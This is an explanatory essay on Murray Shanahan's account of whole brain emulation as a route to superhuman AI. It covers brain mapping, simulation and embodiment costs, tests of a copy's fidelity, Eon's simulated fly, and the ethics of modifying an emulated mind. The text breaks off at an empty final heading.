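# Murray Shanahan on whole brain emulation as a route to superhuman AI

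## What Shanahan means by whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to make a working copy of a particular brain on non-biological hardware, using a map detailed enough for the copy to behave like the original. Murray Shanahan devotes a chapter to the idea in *The Technological Singularity* (2015), an introduction for general readers to the possibility that artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence.

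Shanahan is a computer scientist by training. According to Imperial College London, he became a full professor there in 2006 and joined Google DeepMind in 2017, two years after the book came out. He still held both posts when he co-wrote *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026), a report on how to judge whether an AI system is conscious. His earlier book *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) is about cognition and consciousness, and he was scientific adviser on *Ex Machina*, a film about whether a robot has a mind.

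The publisher, Penguin Random House, describes the aim of the 2015 book as investigating a range of scenarios, with no attempt at prediction. Shanahan took the same line in Imperial College London's news item *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book*: nobody knows what human-level AI will be like, or even whether it will be human-like or "an alien sort of intelligence", but people can make educated guesses and prepare. John Wyatt (2020), in a review of *The Technological Singularity*, reports that Shanahan warns against two opposite mistakes, thinking that human-level AI is just around the corner and thinking that it will never come. (Wyatt also credits him with one fairly definite forecast, of an AI at about the level of a mouse, so the book is not quite free of predictions.)

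Shanahan considers two routes to human-level AI. One starts from biology, and whole brain emulation is its most literal form. On the other, engineers build AI from scratch. According to a review on the site Techietonics, his book describes an engineered AI that uses machine learning to build a probabilistic model of the world, then an optimisation procedure to find the actions that earn the most reward according to that model. Nick Bostrom had drawn much the same distinction a year earlier in *Superintelligence*, which the online guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises as a choice between developing intelligent algorithms by hand and replicating a human brain in great detail. The blog post *Uploads and Emulations*, which accompanies a book on virtual humans, uses Shanahan's label "Engineering AI" for the approach its writers think realistic, and finds nothing to suggest that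 emulation is doable.

An engineer who starts from scratch has to find methods that produce intelligence, but someone who copies a brain can, in principle, succeed without knowing why the brain is intelligent, because the copied parts should reproduce its intelligence. A successful copy of a human brain would be human-like from the start, with a particular person's memories and habits, whereas engineered AI might be alien. What Shanahan calls brain-inspired AI falls between the two approaches, because it follows the brain's organising principles but need not copy any particular person's brain.

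### A copy of a particular brain

For the purposes of emulation, a brain is a very large network of neurons, cells that signal to one another. A human brain has tens of billions of them. A neuron collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When it becomes excited enough, it sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, down another fibre, the axon. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change as an animal learns, so many neuroscientists think the brain stores its memories in the pattern of synaptic connections. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

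Shanahan describes whole brain emulation in three stages: mapping the brain, simulating its activity, and embodying the simulation by connecting it to a real or virtual body. Mapping alone is not enough because a connectome records the brain's wiring but not its activity.

The technical groundwork was already there. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, proposed scanning a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that it would behave in essentially the same way. They also drew a line between emulation and simulation, which is easiest to see in their notation. Suppose that a system is in state x(t) at time t, and that a rule f takes that state and the incoming signals I and produces the next state:

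x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A further rule g turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It *simulates* the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the original only if F and f are the same rule under a one-to-one pairing of the two systems' states. An emulation must therefore reproduce the original's internal state changes as well as its outputs, at whatever level of detail the modeller has chosen.

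Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep this distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if you ask it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the brain of the person who wrote it.

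Shanahan uses the word "simulation" more loosely than Sandberg and Bostrom do. He uses it for the stage of computing neural activity, and in his papers he sometimes calls a neuron-by-neuron copy a digital simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom would call such a copy an emulation, so the difference is only in wording.

The word "particular" in Shanahan's definition matters more. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species from one that keeps most of the memories and skills of a single individual. A copy that behaved like a normal human being, but not like any particular person, would fall short of Shanahan's definition.

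### The premise about behaviour

According to *Whole brain emulation*, Carlos Grande's reading notes on the book, the idea assumes that a person's behavior depends only on the physical processes in the brain that link signals from the senses to signals to the muscles. If so, a device that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones would do what the person would have done, given the same body and surroundings, whether it was made of cells or silicon.

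This is a modest philosophical assumption. It rules out little more than a soul that steers the body from outside physics. Wyatt quotes Shanahan as saying that ideas about the singularity rest partly on "a small number of fairly conservative philosophical assumptions", and this one fits that description.

Shanahan's premise is not enough on its own to show that a brain can be emulated. Sandberg and Bostrom list several further assumptions. A computer must be able to calculate brain activity, or the parts it cannot calculate must make no difference to behaviour. Emulating the brain and some parts of the body must be enough, without the whole body. And there must be some level of detail, coarser than individual atoms, below which the fine structure doesn't matter. A physicalist biologist could accept Shanahan's premise and still conclude that nobody will ever emulate a brain, because she believes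 that every molecule in a synapse matters.

The premise about behaviour implies only that the copy would talk and act like the original, which includes insisting that it was conscious. It does not imply that the copy would have experiences. The premise is easy to confuse with functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Applied to consciousness, functionalism implies that a copy with the right organisation would be conscious.

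Some people accept the premise but reject functionalism. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Shanahan discusses the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who hold that a digital simulation of a human brain, accurate down to the synapse, would experience nothing even if nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. *Replication Ethics* (2017) makes the more cautious point that consciousness might depend on the physical material as well as the organisation, in which case a working emulation need not be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom also separate behaviour from experience in their criteria for success. They say that an emulation good enough to take over a person's job and fool that person's acquaintances requires no strong metaphysical assumptions, but that one with experiences requires the further assumption that different physical systems can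 realise the same mental state.

Shanahan leaves open whether functionalism is true, writing that his aim in the paper is neither to champion it nor to reject the theory that Tononi and Koch defend. The question was still open in 2026, when Chandaria and colleagues noted that computational functionalism, the version on which the right computation is enough for consciousness, is popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description that each takes to be critical, from behaviour to computation, to a system's intrinsic causal structure, to the living organism and its environment. A working digital emulation would match its original in behaviour and, at the chosen level of detail, in computation. Whether it matched at the deeper levels would depend on the hardware and the body, so two people could agree on everything the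 emulation did and still disagree about whether it felt anything.

### What small errors would do

No map of a brain will be perfect. Shanahan has an argument that it need not be, which goes roughly as follows in Grande's notes:

1. If the mapping and the simulation were both perfect, the simulated neurons would behave just like the real ones, singly and together, given the same input.
2. Real mapping will contain small inaccuracies, and these will eventually make the activity of the copy diverge from that of the original.
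3. If the microscopic deviations are small enough, the copy's outward behaviour will still be indistinguishable from the original's.
4. So, to an observer, the copy will seem to make the same decisions and perform the same actions in any given circumstances.

The conclusion is too strong if taken literally. Neural activity produces behaviour, so if the activity of two brains diverges for long enough, their behaviour should diverge too. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a system of only three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until its behaviour can't be predicted. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced a sensory decision. Even if the original and the copy spent a year in identical rooms, they would not say the same sentences.

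A better reading of the argument, which comes mostly from Sandberg and Bostrom, compares an emulation with the range of things the original might have done. If you could rewind a person to this morning and run the day again, random fluctuations in the neurons would probably make the second day differ from the first in small ways, and nobody would conclude that a different person had lived it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if the errors in the model are smaller than the brain's own noise, the copy's history will be practically indistinguishable from a *possible* history of the original. A copy that orders coffee on a day when the original would have ordered tea has not failed if the original sometimes orders coffee, but a copy of a lifelong teetotaller that orders whisky every night probably has.

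This saves the argument but makes it depend heavily on the words "small enough". Whether mapping errors could ever be that small depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In some systems, large-scale behaviour is insensitive to small-scale detail. For example, one can predict what a computer program will do without tracking the electric currents in the chip. In others, such as a turbulent fluid, one cannot predict the large-scale behaviour without simulating the small-scale detail. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain resembled the fluid at every scale. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details a faithful emulation needs as one of the field's central unresolved problems. Shanahan's argument shows that a copy need not be perfect, but it does not establish how much error is tolerable.

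Noise also differs from a mistake in the map, because noise changes from moment to moment and tends not to alter a person's character, while a synapse that the mapping software overlooked is missing permanently. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that manual checking of the wiring map of a fruit-fly larva's brain suggested that it had left out some connections. They argue that similar omissions in a human emulation could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. The copy might then be wholly in character but not remember its own wedding, and an observer who never raised the subject would find nothing wrong.

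### Judging whether a copy is faithful

Whether an emulation is indistinguishable from the original depends on who is judging. Sandberg and Bostrom imagine a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who know the original person cannot tell which of the two is answering. This is much harder than convincing a stranger in a chat, but the result still depends on what the acquaintances think to ask.

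Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation, propose a more systematic approach. They define *fidelity* as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's, and they would measure it with batteries of tests at two levels. At the network level, they would compare how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes are distributed, how strongly the activity of different neurons is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These measures are mostly statistical, which makes them suitable for an emulation that diverges from the original, since two networks can have the same firing statistics without producing a single matching sequence of spikes.

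At the level of the person, the tests are largely ones that psychologists already use. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears while ignoring the word, which may name a different colour. In the N-back task, they identify when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Linssen and Koene would add personalised tests of the individual's private memories and professional skills. The emulation should perform as the original would, rather than as well as possible. If the original had dyslexia, the copy should have it too.

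Linssen and Koene's proposal improves on an unspecified observer because it replaces one vague question with many that can be answered. It also makes fidelity a matter of degree. A cheaper scan or a coarser model might lower the scores on some tests slightly, and people could reasonably disagree about which losses to accept. But Linssen and Koene assume that emulation is feasible, so their proposal offers a way to grade emulations and no evidence that anyone can build one.

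Testing the copy has other limits, several of which Linssen and Koene acknowledge. There is no agreed battery of tests, and nobody knows what score would be good enough. Being uploaded might change a person's desires and personality, so they suggest testing the copy straight after the procedure, before it has had time to change. Detailed mapping of the kind that Zanichelli and colleagues describe takes place after death and destroys the brain, so the original person would have to take the tests beforehand, and there would be no record for checking memories the tests didn't cover. Linssen and Koene conclude that even a comprehensive battery is "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity.

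Shanahan's conclusion is about what the copy would do in *any* circumstances, and a finite list of tests samples only a few of them. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They want tests that go beyond predicting ordinary activity, by putting the emulation in a body to see how it behaves, then disturbing its neurons in controlled ways and comparing its response with the living brain's. The disturbance test would be the most likely to reveal a model that had only learned to imitate its original.

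## What mapping, simulating and embodying a brain would take

In Shanahan's three stages, the simulation is built from the map of the brain, and the simulation is then embodied, so mistakes in one stage carry into the next. If the map were inaccurate, the copy would be inaccurate too, even if the simulation were flawless.

### Mapping

The first stage, mapping, produces what Grande's notes call an "exquisitely detailed blueprint of a particular brain at a particular time". According to Zanichelli and colleagues, neuroscientists make such maps today by chemically fixing a dead brain to preserve its structure, cutting it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photographing every slice with an electron microscope. The slices have to be this thin because, as Jain and Lichtman explain in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026), tissue just above or below a nerve fibre would otherwise blur its image.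 Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice.

The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two neurons into one, and human proofreaders have to find these errors. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has many more branches. At 40 hours each, proofreading the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take one person about 1.4 million working years.

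The images also take up a great deal of storage. Each pixel covers a cube of tissue about 10 nanometres on a side, so a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 of them. At one byte per pixel, that is a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. A mouse brain would need about 500 petabytes. A human brain has a volume of about a million cubic millimetres, so it would need about a million petabytes.

When Shanahan's book came out, the only animal with a complete connectome was *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 proofread neurons and over 50 million synapses. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for it, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of proofreaders worked on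 the map for six years, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*.

In September 2026 another team published a map of a male fly. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts it at 166,000 neurons, and Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as covering the nerve cord as well as the brain. The nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings, so mapping it would be useful for making a simulated fly walk.

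A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. Schons reports that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run in parallel for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough. He has three advances in mind. Expansion microscopy swells tissue up to twenty times, so ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts human proofreading about eighty-fold.

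This looks optimistic by Schons's own figures. He says that proofreading a rodent neuron now costs about $1,000. An eighty-fold saving would cut that to $12.50, which is still nearly $900 million for a whole mouse brain, so the barcodes would have to provide most of the remaining saving. Elsewhere in the essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years. Even on the cautious figures, a mouse connectome looks like a large scientific project of a familiar kind. A human connectome is much further off, and Schons extrapolates that the first would cost about $100 billion.

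These maps are also limited because electron microscopes mostly show shapes, a problem more money would not fix. They show where two neurons meet, but very little about the molecules there. Jain and Lichtman say the maps lack the types of receptor, the ion channels that make a neuron more or less excitable, and neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly changing its wiring. Modellers also need synapse strengths, which the wiring diagram does not include. Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), adds hormones and the direct electrical connections between neurons. He points out that drugs can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without altering the connectome.

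A map of a single moment also leaves out the rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken. Without those rules, a copy might keep its old memories but be unable to form new ones.

Better mapping could narrow these gaps, which come from the current method. Expansion microscopy lets researchers stain particular proteins in the same tissue whose wiring they are tracing. But a blueprint detailed enough for Shanahan's purpose would have to contain much more than a connectome.

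### Simulation

In the second stage, engineers combine the map with equations for how neurons behave, and a computer calculates which neurons fire and when. The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a standard choice, according to Grande's notes. In this model, a neuron's membrane is a thin insulating wall with different electrical charges on its two sides. Charged atoms cross the wall through channels that open and close depending on the voltage. When incoming signals raise the voltage far enough, sodium channels open and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. This runaway process produces the spike. The sodium channels then shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls back. The computer calculates these changes in very small time steps.

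Grande reports the book's arithmetic on whether computers are fast enough. Even an excited neuron fires only once every few milliseconds. Between two spikes, a desktop processor running at 3 GHz, or three billion cycles a second, can perform more than ten million operations. One processor can therefore simulate many neurons, and many processors can run in parallel.

If simulating one neuron from one spike to the next takes 1,000 operations, an illustrative figure that does not come from the book, then one processor can handle 10,000 neurons. A mouse brain of 70 million neurons would need 7,000 processors, and a human brain of 86 billion would need 8.6 million.

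| Operations per neuron between spikes | Neurons per processor | Processors for a mouse | Processors for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 8.6 million |
| 5,000 (one for each of 5,000 synapses) | 2,000 | 35,000 | 43 million |
| 100,000 (1,000 for each of 100 segments) | 100 | 700,000 | 860 million |

The lower rows show why a more detailed simulation needs much more computation. A human neuron has thousands of synapses, so even one operation per synapse takes several times the number of operations originally allowed. Voltage also varies from one part of a neuron to another. If the modeller divides the neuron's branches into a hundred segments and runs the equations in each, the computation increases a hundredfold. Modelling receptors, neuromodulators and learning rules would add more.

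According to Grande's notes, the book concludes that the best computers of the mid-2010s could have simulated a whole mouse brain if a low level of physical detail was enough and if anyone had had the blueprint. Whether that level of detail is enough is still unsettled.

Computers have since become much faster, and speed of calculation is no longer the main difficulty. Schons estimates that, with the simplest neuron models, simulating a mouse brain would take about 20 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once) and a human brain about 20,000. These chips would spend most of their time moving data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. Their model ran at 1/120th the speed of a real brain, mainly because the chips had to wait for messages from one another.

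The Fudan model also did not copy any particular person's brain. Its builders extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual neurons, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model shows that computers can handle as many neurons as a human brain has, but not whether the simulated neurons would behave as a person's do.

### Power and neuromorphic hardware

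A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Tianhe-2, the most powerful supercomputer of 2013, used about 24 megawatts, or 1.2 million times as much. (Grande's notes print this as "24M MW", evidently a slip.) The brain also takes up little more than a litre, while Tianhe-2 occupied 720 square metres. The comparison is inexact, because Tianhe-2 was not emulating a brain, and a real emulation might have needed more or less power. But it explains why Shanahan was interested in other kinds of hardware, since a mobile robot could hardly carry an emulation that needed megawatts of power.

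One alternative is neuromorphic hardware, chips whose components behave physically like neurons. A conventional chip performs hundreds of arithmetic operations to work out how one neuron's voltage changes over a few milliseconds. These involve thousands of transistor switchings, each of which uses energy. On the analogue kind of neuromorphic chip that Grande describes, a component's own voltage rises and falls as the neuron's would, so the chip doesn't have to calculate it. Wyatt also picks out neuromorphic hardware as one of the promising approaches in the book. Grande also mentions a more speculative candidate, quantum-dot cellular automata. These tiny switching devices would use very little power and pack together very densely.

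Neuromorphic chips make the most sense once engineers know which features of a neuron they have to copy. If a neuromodulator turns out to matter, a programmer can add it to a software model in an afternoon, but a chip designer may have to start again. Efficient hardware also doesn't supply the numbers a model needs, which are now scarcer than computing power. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than enough for the worm, but nobody has a good working model of the worm's brain.

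To get those numbers, researchers have to observe living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore list recording brain activity as a core capability, alongside mapping and emulation. Shanahan's three stages, at least as Grande reports them, do not include recording. The omission is understandable because researchers could work out how each neuron behaves from a complete enough blueprint, though nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

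Recording is also hard to scale up. The best recordings of the worm capture about half its neurons for a few minutes, and optical methods record around a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned its brain, in a project that has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that modellers will have to infer a human brain's activity from its structure and molecules, a problem that remains unsolved.

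### Embodiment

At the third stage, engineers connect the simulation to the outside world, so that it receives signals like those from the senses and sends signals like those to the muscles. Wyatt reports that its body could be a robot or a virtual body with a virtual environment to explore.

Shanahan's definition makes embodiment necessary, because a simulated brain with no inputs or outputs doesn't behave at all. Other writers give the body less prominence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists Bostrom's steps as scanning, translation of the scans into a model, and simulation. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg asks for "an adequate virtual or real embodiment", but only in a parenthesis.

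Linssen and Lemmens argue in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (2016) that even an uploaded person would need a body, though not necessarily a human one. They think this because the brain areas that handle sensation and movement are so entangled with those involved in planning and judgement that nobody could separate out a purely thinking part.

The choice between a robot and a virtual body affects how fast the hardware must be. A robot has to keep up with the physical world. If its brain ran at the speed of the Fudan model, it would take two minutes to react to something a person reacts to in a second. A virtual world can slow down to match the simulation.

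People who have tried to attach a body to an emulated fly brain found it difficult. Mandelbaum nevertheless thinks it would be "a small roadblock at most" for anyone who can already copy a whole brain. Linssen and Lemmens also expect little difficulty, because the signals in the nerves that run to the muscles are fairly simple and existing prostheses already read them.

### Eon's simulated fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fruit fly whose behaviour depends partly on a copied connectome. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives the technical details. The brain is an existing model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, built from the female fly's map. Its neurons are of the "leaky integrate-and-fire" type, much simpler than Hodgkin–Huxley neurons: each adds up its inputs, gradually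 loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The body is a physics simulation with 87 joints, modelled on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, in a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg, for example, activates taste neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome.
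3. The program reads a few "descending" neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as turning or walking faster.
4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, carry out the instructions. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

In the video the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, sets off again and eats. Signals from a model of the fly's visual system reach the brain, but Eon calls them "somewhat decorative" because so far they hardly affect what the fly does. In the brain model, neurons that trigger escape respond to an approaching object, but the body does not yet flee.

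Eon's engineers acknowledge the simulation's limitations. It uses only a handful of descending neurons, whereas a real fly has over 1,000. The engineers set by hand how strongly a given neuron affects, for example, the speed of a turn. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the simulated fly cannot benefit from experience as a real one does. The engineers also say their results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

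*The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Human Progress' repost of the original announcement, reports 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, but that figure is for the earlier brain model, which had no body. Eon's technical account gives no accuracy score for the fly in the video.

The sharpest criticism came from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington. The group connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make it walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The simulated fly walked, even though a worm's nervous system has no legs to control. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network connected to the fly body in this way might do the same. If so, a simulated fly that walks is very weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's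 brain.

This objection is strongest against the walking, which Eon's trained controllers would produce reasonably well whatever brain was connected to them. It is weaker against the timing of grooming and feeding, because the connectome determines which descending neurons respond to dust or sugar. The obvious control would be to scramble the connectome. If the fly still cleaned its antennae when dusty, the wiring would not explain the behavior, but Eon's account describes no such test. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it is fair to say the fly is "not a full blown copy". It is also not a copy of any particular fly, since its brain, body and manner of walking come from different animals.

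### Does the copier have to understand the brain?

Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly hypothesise that engineers can copy a brain without knowing why it is intelligent. They say that an emulator needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. Knowing why a piece of cortex has its particular organisation is a separate matter. Similarly, someone could accurately copy a book in a language she cannot read if she knew which marks were letters and which were stains.

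Steven Byrnes, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), doubts that this would work, mainly because, in effect, nobody knows which details of a neuron a simulation must copy. One of his examples is the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses when a mother suckles her young. Researchers knew exactly what these cells did and could reach them unusually easily, but still needed decades to build a model in which the pulses emerged from the properties of the individual cells. The cells turned out to release signals from their dendrites, which normally receive them. Byrnes also describes neurons involved in learning to avoid a food, whose chemistry retains a trace of a taste for hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depended only on the last few seconds would find the data baffling.

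Byrnes argues that not knowing what brain circuits do also makes errors hard to diagnose. If a simulated brain doesn't behave like the original, an engineer who knows what each circuit is for can work out which missing detail might be responsible, but one who has only a list of neurons and connections doesn't know whether to look for a wrong synapse or an unmeasured gene.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes at length, takes the opposite view. He argues that because brains evolved to process signals reliably, the physical variables that carry the signals should be largely insulated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears already work this way, passing on the relevant signals without reproducing the ear's biology. Hanson may be right about most neurons, but the insulation fails in Byrnes's examples, and nobody knows how common such cases are.

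The two sides are answering slightly different questions, so neither has refuted the other. The oxytocin researchers eventually discovered a fact about components, the kind Sandberg and Bostrom would put in their database. The neuromodulators and hormones on Mandelbaum's list also make the database much larger, but recording them doesn't require a theory of intelligence. So the reply that understanding the components is enough seems correct in principle. Byrnes's point is about how people come to understand the components, and the history supports it, because the researchers found the right low-level facts by knowing what high-level behaviour they had to explain.

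The worm *C. elegans* is the usual test case, but the evidence from it is not decisive. The McGovern Institute quotes Davy Deng, who works on emulating small animals, as concluding from decades of failure with the worm that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. But Schons points out that a crawling worm is exceptionally hard to record because its body twists faster than tracking software can follow, so the failure may partly reflect a lack of data about what its neurons do.

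Zanichelli and colleagues propose to settle the question by experiment. Researchers would collect data on the wiring, molecules and activity of the same individual worms, fish and flies, then test which details a model can omit and still behave correctly. Engineers could then learn which details matter without first having a theory of the whole brain, though they would probably learn a good deal about brain function in the process.

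Schons thinks a well-validated model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. If it does, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s at a cost of about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten this much, because many of the slow steps involve handling living or preserved tissue. He also expects modellers to pool data from many individuals, so the first emulations would be generic brains without any one person's memories and personality. Even if his dates are right, the human emulation of the late 2040s would not yet be what Shanahan means by the term.

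## How an emulated brain could become superhuman

A perfect emulation of a human brain would be exactly as clever as the person it copied. The philosopher David Chalmers saw this as a weakness of the approach in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a method of making AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same problem, because beyond a certain point a better technique yields only a more faithful copy. To get superhuman AI this way, engineers would have to change the copy or the way they run it.

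Perkowitz (2016), reviewing Shanahan's book in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, reports that Shanahan starts with an artificial mouse brain, which he expects to "kick-start progress toward human-level AI". Engineers would simulate many more neurons, since a human brain has about a thousand times as many as a mouse's, and would add parts that mice lack, such as modules for language. Shanahan relies on better computers for the extra neurons and on the growing science of human cognition for the extra parts. Perkowitz says Shanahan recognises that this depends on unspecified future breakthroughs.

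Engineers would have to design a language module for an emulated mouse brain, because mice don't have one to copy, and they would need to know a good deal about how brains produce language. Emulation was attractive because it seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary. The upgraded mouse brain would also no longer be a copy of any particular brain, so it would count as brain-inspired AI rather than emulation. Engineers could avoid the difficulty by emulating a human brain directly and using the mouse emulation only as practice.

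Shanahan is more confident about what would follow human-level AI. Perkowitz reports that Shanahan thinks human-level AI would "almost inevitably" lead to superintelligence. According to the publisher's description of *The Technological Singularity*, reprinted on Goodreads, the transition could be very rapid.

### Getting more work out of the same mind

The simplest improvement is to run the emulation faster. Perkowitz explains that electronic signals take nanoseconds while the brain's take milliseconds, which makes electronic signals about a million times faster. But a computer has to perform many operations to simulate one neuron, and its chips have to wait for one another. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a human emulation on about 20,000 GPUs could run at most about five times faster than a biological brain.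 It assumes that the computer updates every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and that all the chips must finish one update before any can start the next. At ten times normal speed, the chips would have 10 microseconds per update, but the arithmetic alone takes about 11. Neuromorphic chips, which don't calculate in steps, might avoid this limit.

Even a large increase in thinking speed doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for physical processes. Suppose a project takes a human scientist 100 days, 20 of which she spends waiting for cells to grow. An emulation that thinks ten times faster would do the other 80 days' work in 8 days but still wait 20 for the cells. It would finish in 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as the human. An infinitely fast mind would still need 20 days. Speed would therefore help most in subjects like pure mathematics, which involve little waiting.

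Engineers could also copy an emulation. If an emulated surgeon spent ten years learning her trade, a thousand copies of her could start work the next morning. However, the copies would start with the same blind spots as well as skills, so a thousand copies of one scientist would probably discover less than a thousand different scientists. They would also need a great deal of hardware. The LessWrong post estimates that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s, a common type of GPU, by the end of 2026. If those chips did nothing else, they could run about 2,000 human emulations.

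An emulation could also work longer hours. In a passage quoted in Wyatt's review of *The Technological Singularity*, Shanahan points out that a brain-inspired AI would not have to find, prepare or eat food. He writes that a whole brain emulation would need less sleep, whereas other brain-inspired AI might need none. A faithful copy would probably still need some, because sleep helps the brain consolidate memories. The gain is useful but modest. A person who sleeps for eight hours and spends two on meals has 14 hours left in the day. An emulation that slept for four hours and never ate would have 20, or 43% more.

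### Changing the mind

Running the emulation faster, copying it or having it work longer hours doesn't change its abilities. Shanahan also considers changing how the simulated brain works. His first example is coffee, since many people take caffeine to think better. Engineers could simulate caffeine's effects on the brain without side effects on the rest of the body. The simulation would need to include the receptors caffeine acts on, which current connectomes mostly leave out. Side effects that arise in the brain, such as anxiety, might remain.

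Engineers would not have to imitate real drugs either. Shanahan writes that a simulated brain would have "innumerable easily modified parameters", which engineers could adjust to suit a particular task. A parameter here might be the strength of a class of synapses or the threshold at which certain neurons fire. The hard part would be knowing which parameters to change. Engineers could proceed by trial and error, making many copies, altering each one slightly and keeping those that did best on a test. This requires little understanding of the brain, but if the emulation were conscious, the failed copies would be people too. A test of reasoning also would not reveal whether a change had made the emulation callous or miserable. The LessWrong post points out that antidepressants alter emotional processing and that a small variation in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Making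 someone much cleverer would presumably take far bigger changes.

The most disturbing change is to what the emulation wants. Shanahan concedes that most humans would object to having their meals and sleep replaced by work, but says engineers could give a "designer brain" a different reward function, which determines how good or bad the brain finds each outcome. The right adjustments would produce a "willing intellectual slave" that wanted only to work. Shanahan remarks that many corporations would think it the perfect employee, especially if it needed no wages.

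If such a system felt nothing, it would be a very good tool. If it were conscious, its willingness to work would be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair, because the corporation would have created that willingness. This weakens the argument a corporation might make that it wrongs nobody by giving the worker exactly what it wants. The case is worse for an emulation than for an AI designed from scratch, because the emulation starts as a copy of a person who liked lunch, friends and days off. When engineers remove those desires, what they do is closer to brainwashing than to recruitment. It is hard to say where the wrong begins, since a simulated cup of coffee seems harmless and a company could produce a willing slave through a long series of small adjustments. By then the copy would no longer behave like the original, so it would not be an emulation in Shanahan's sense.

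### The stricter standard of 2012

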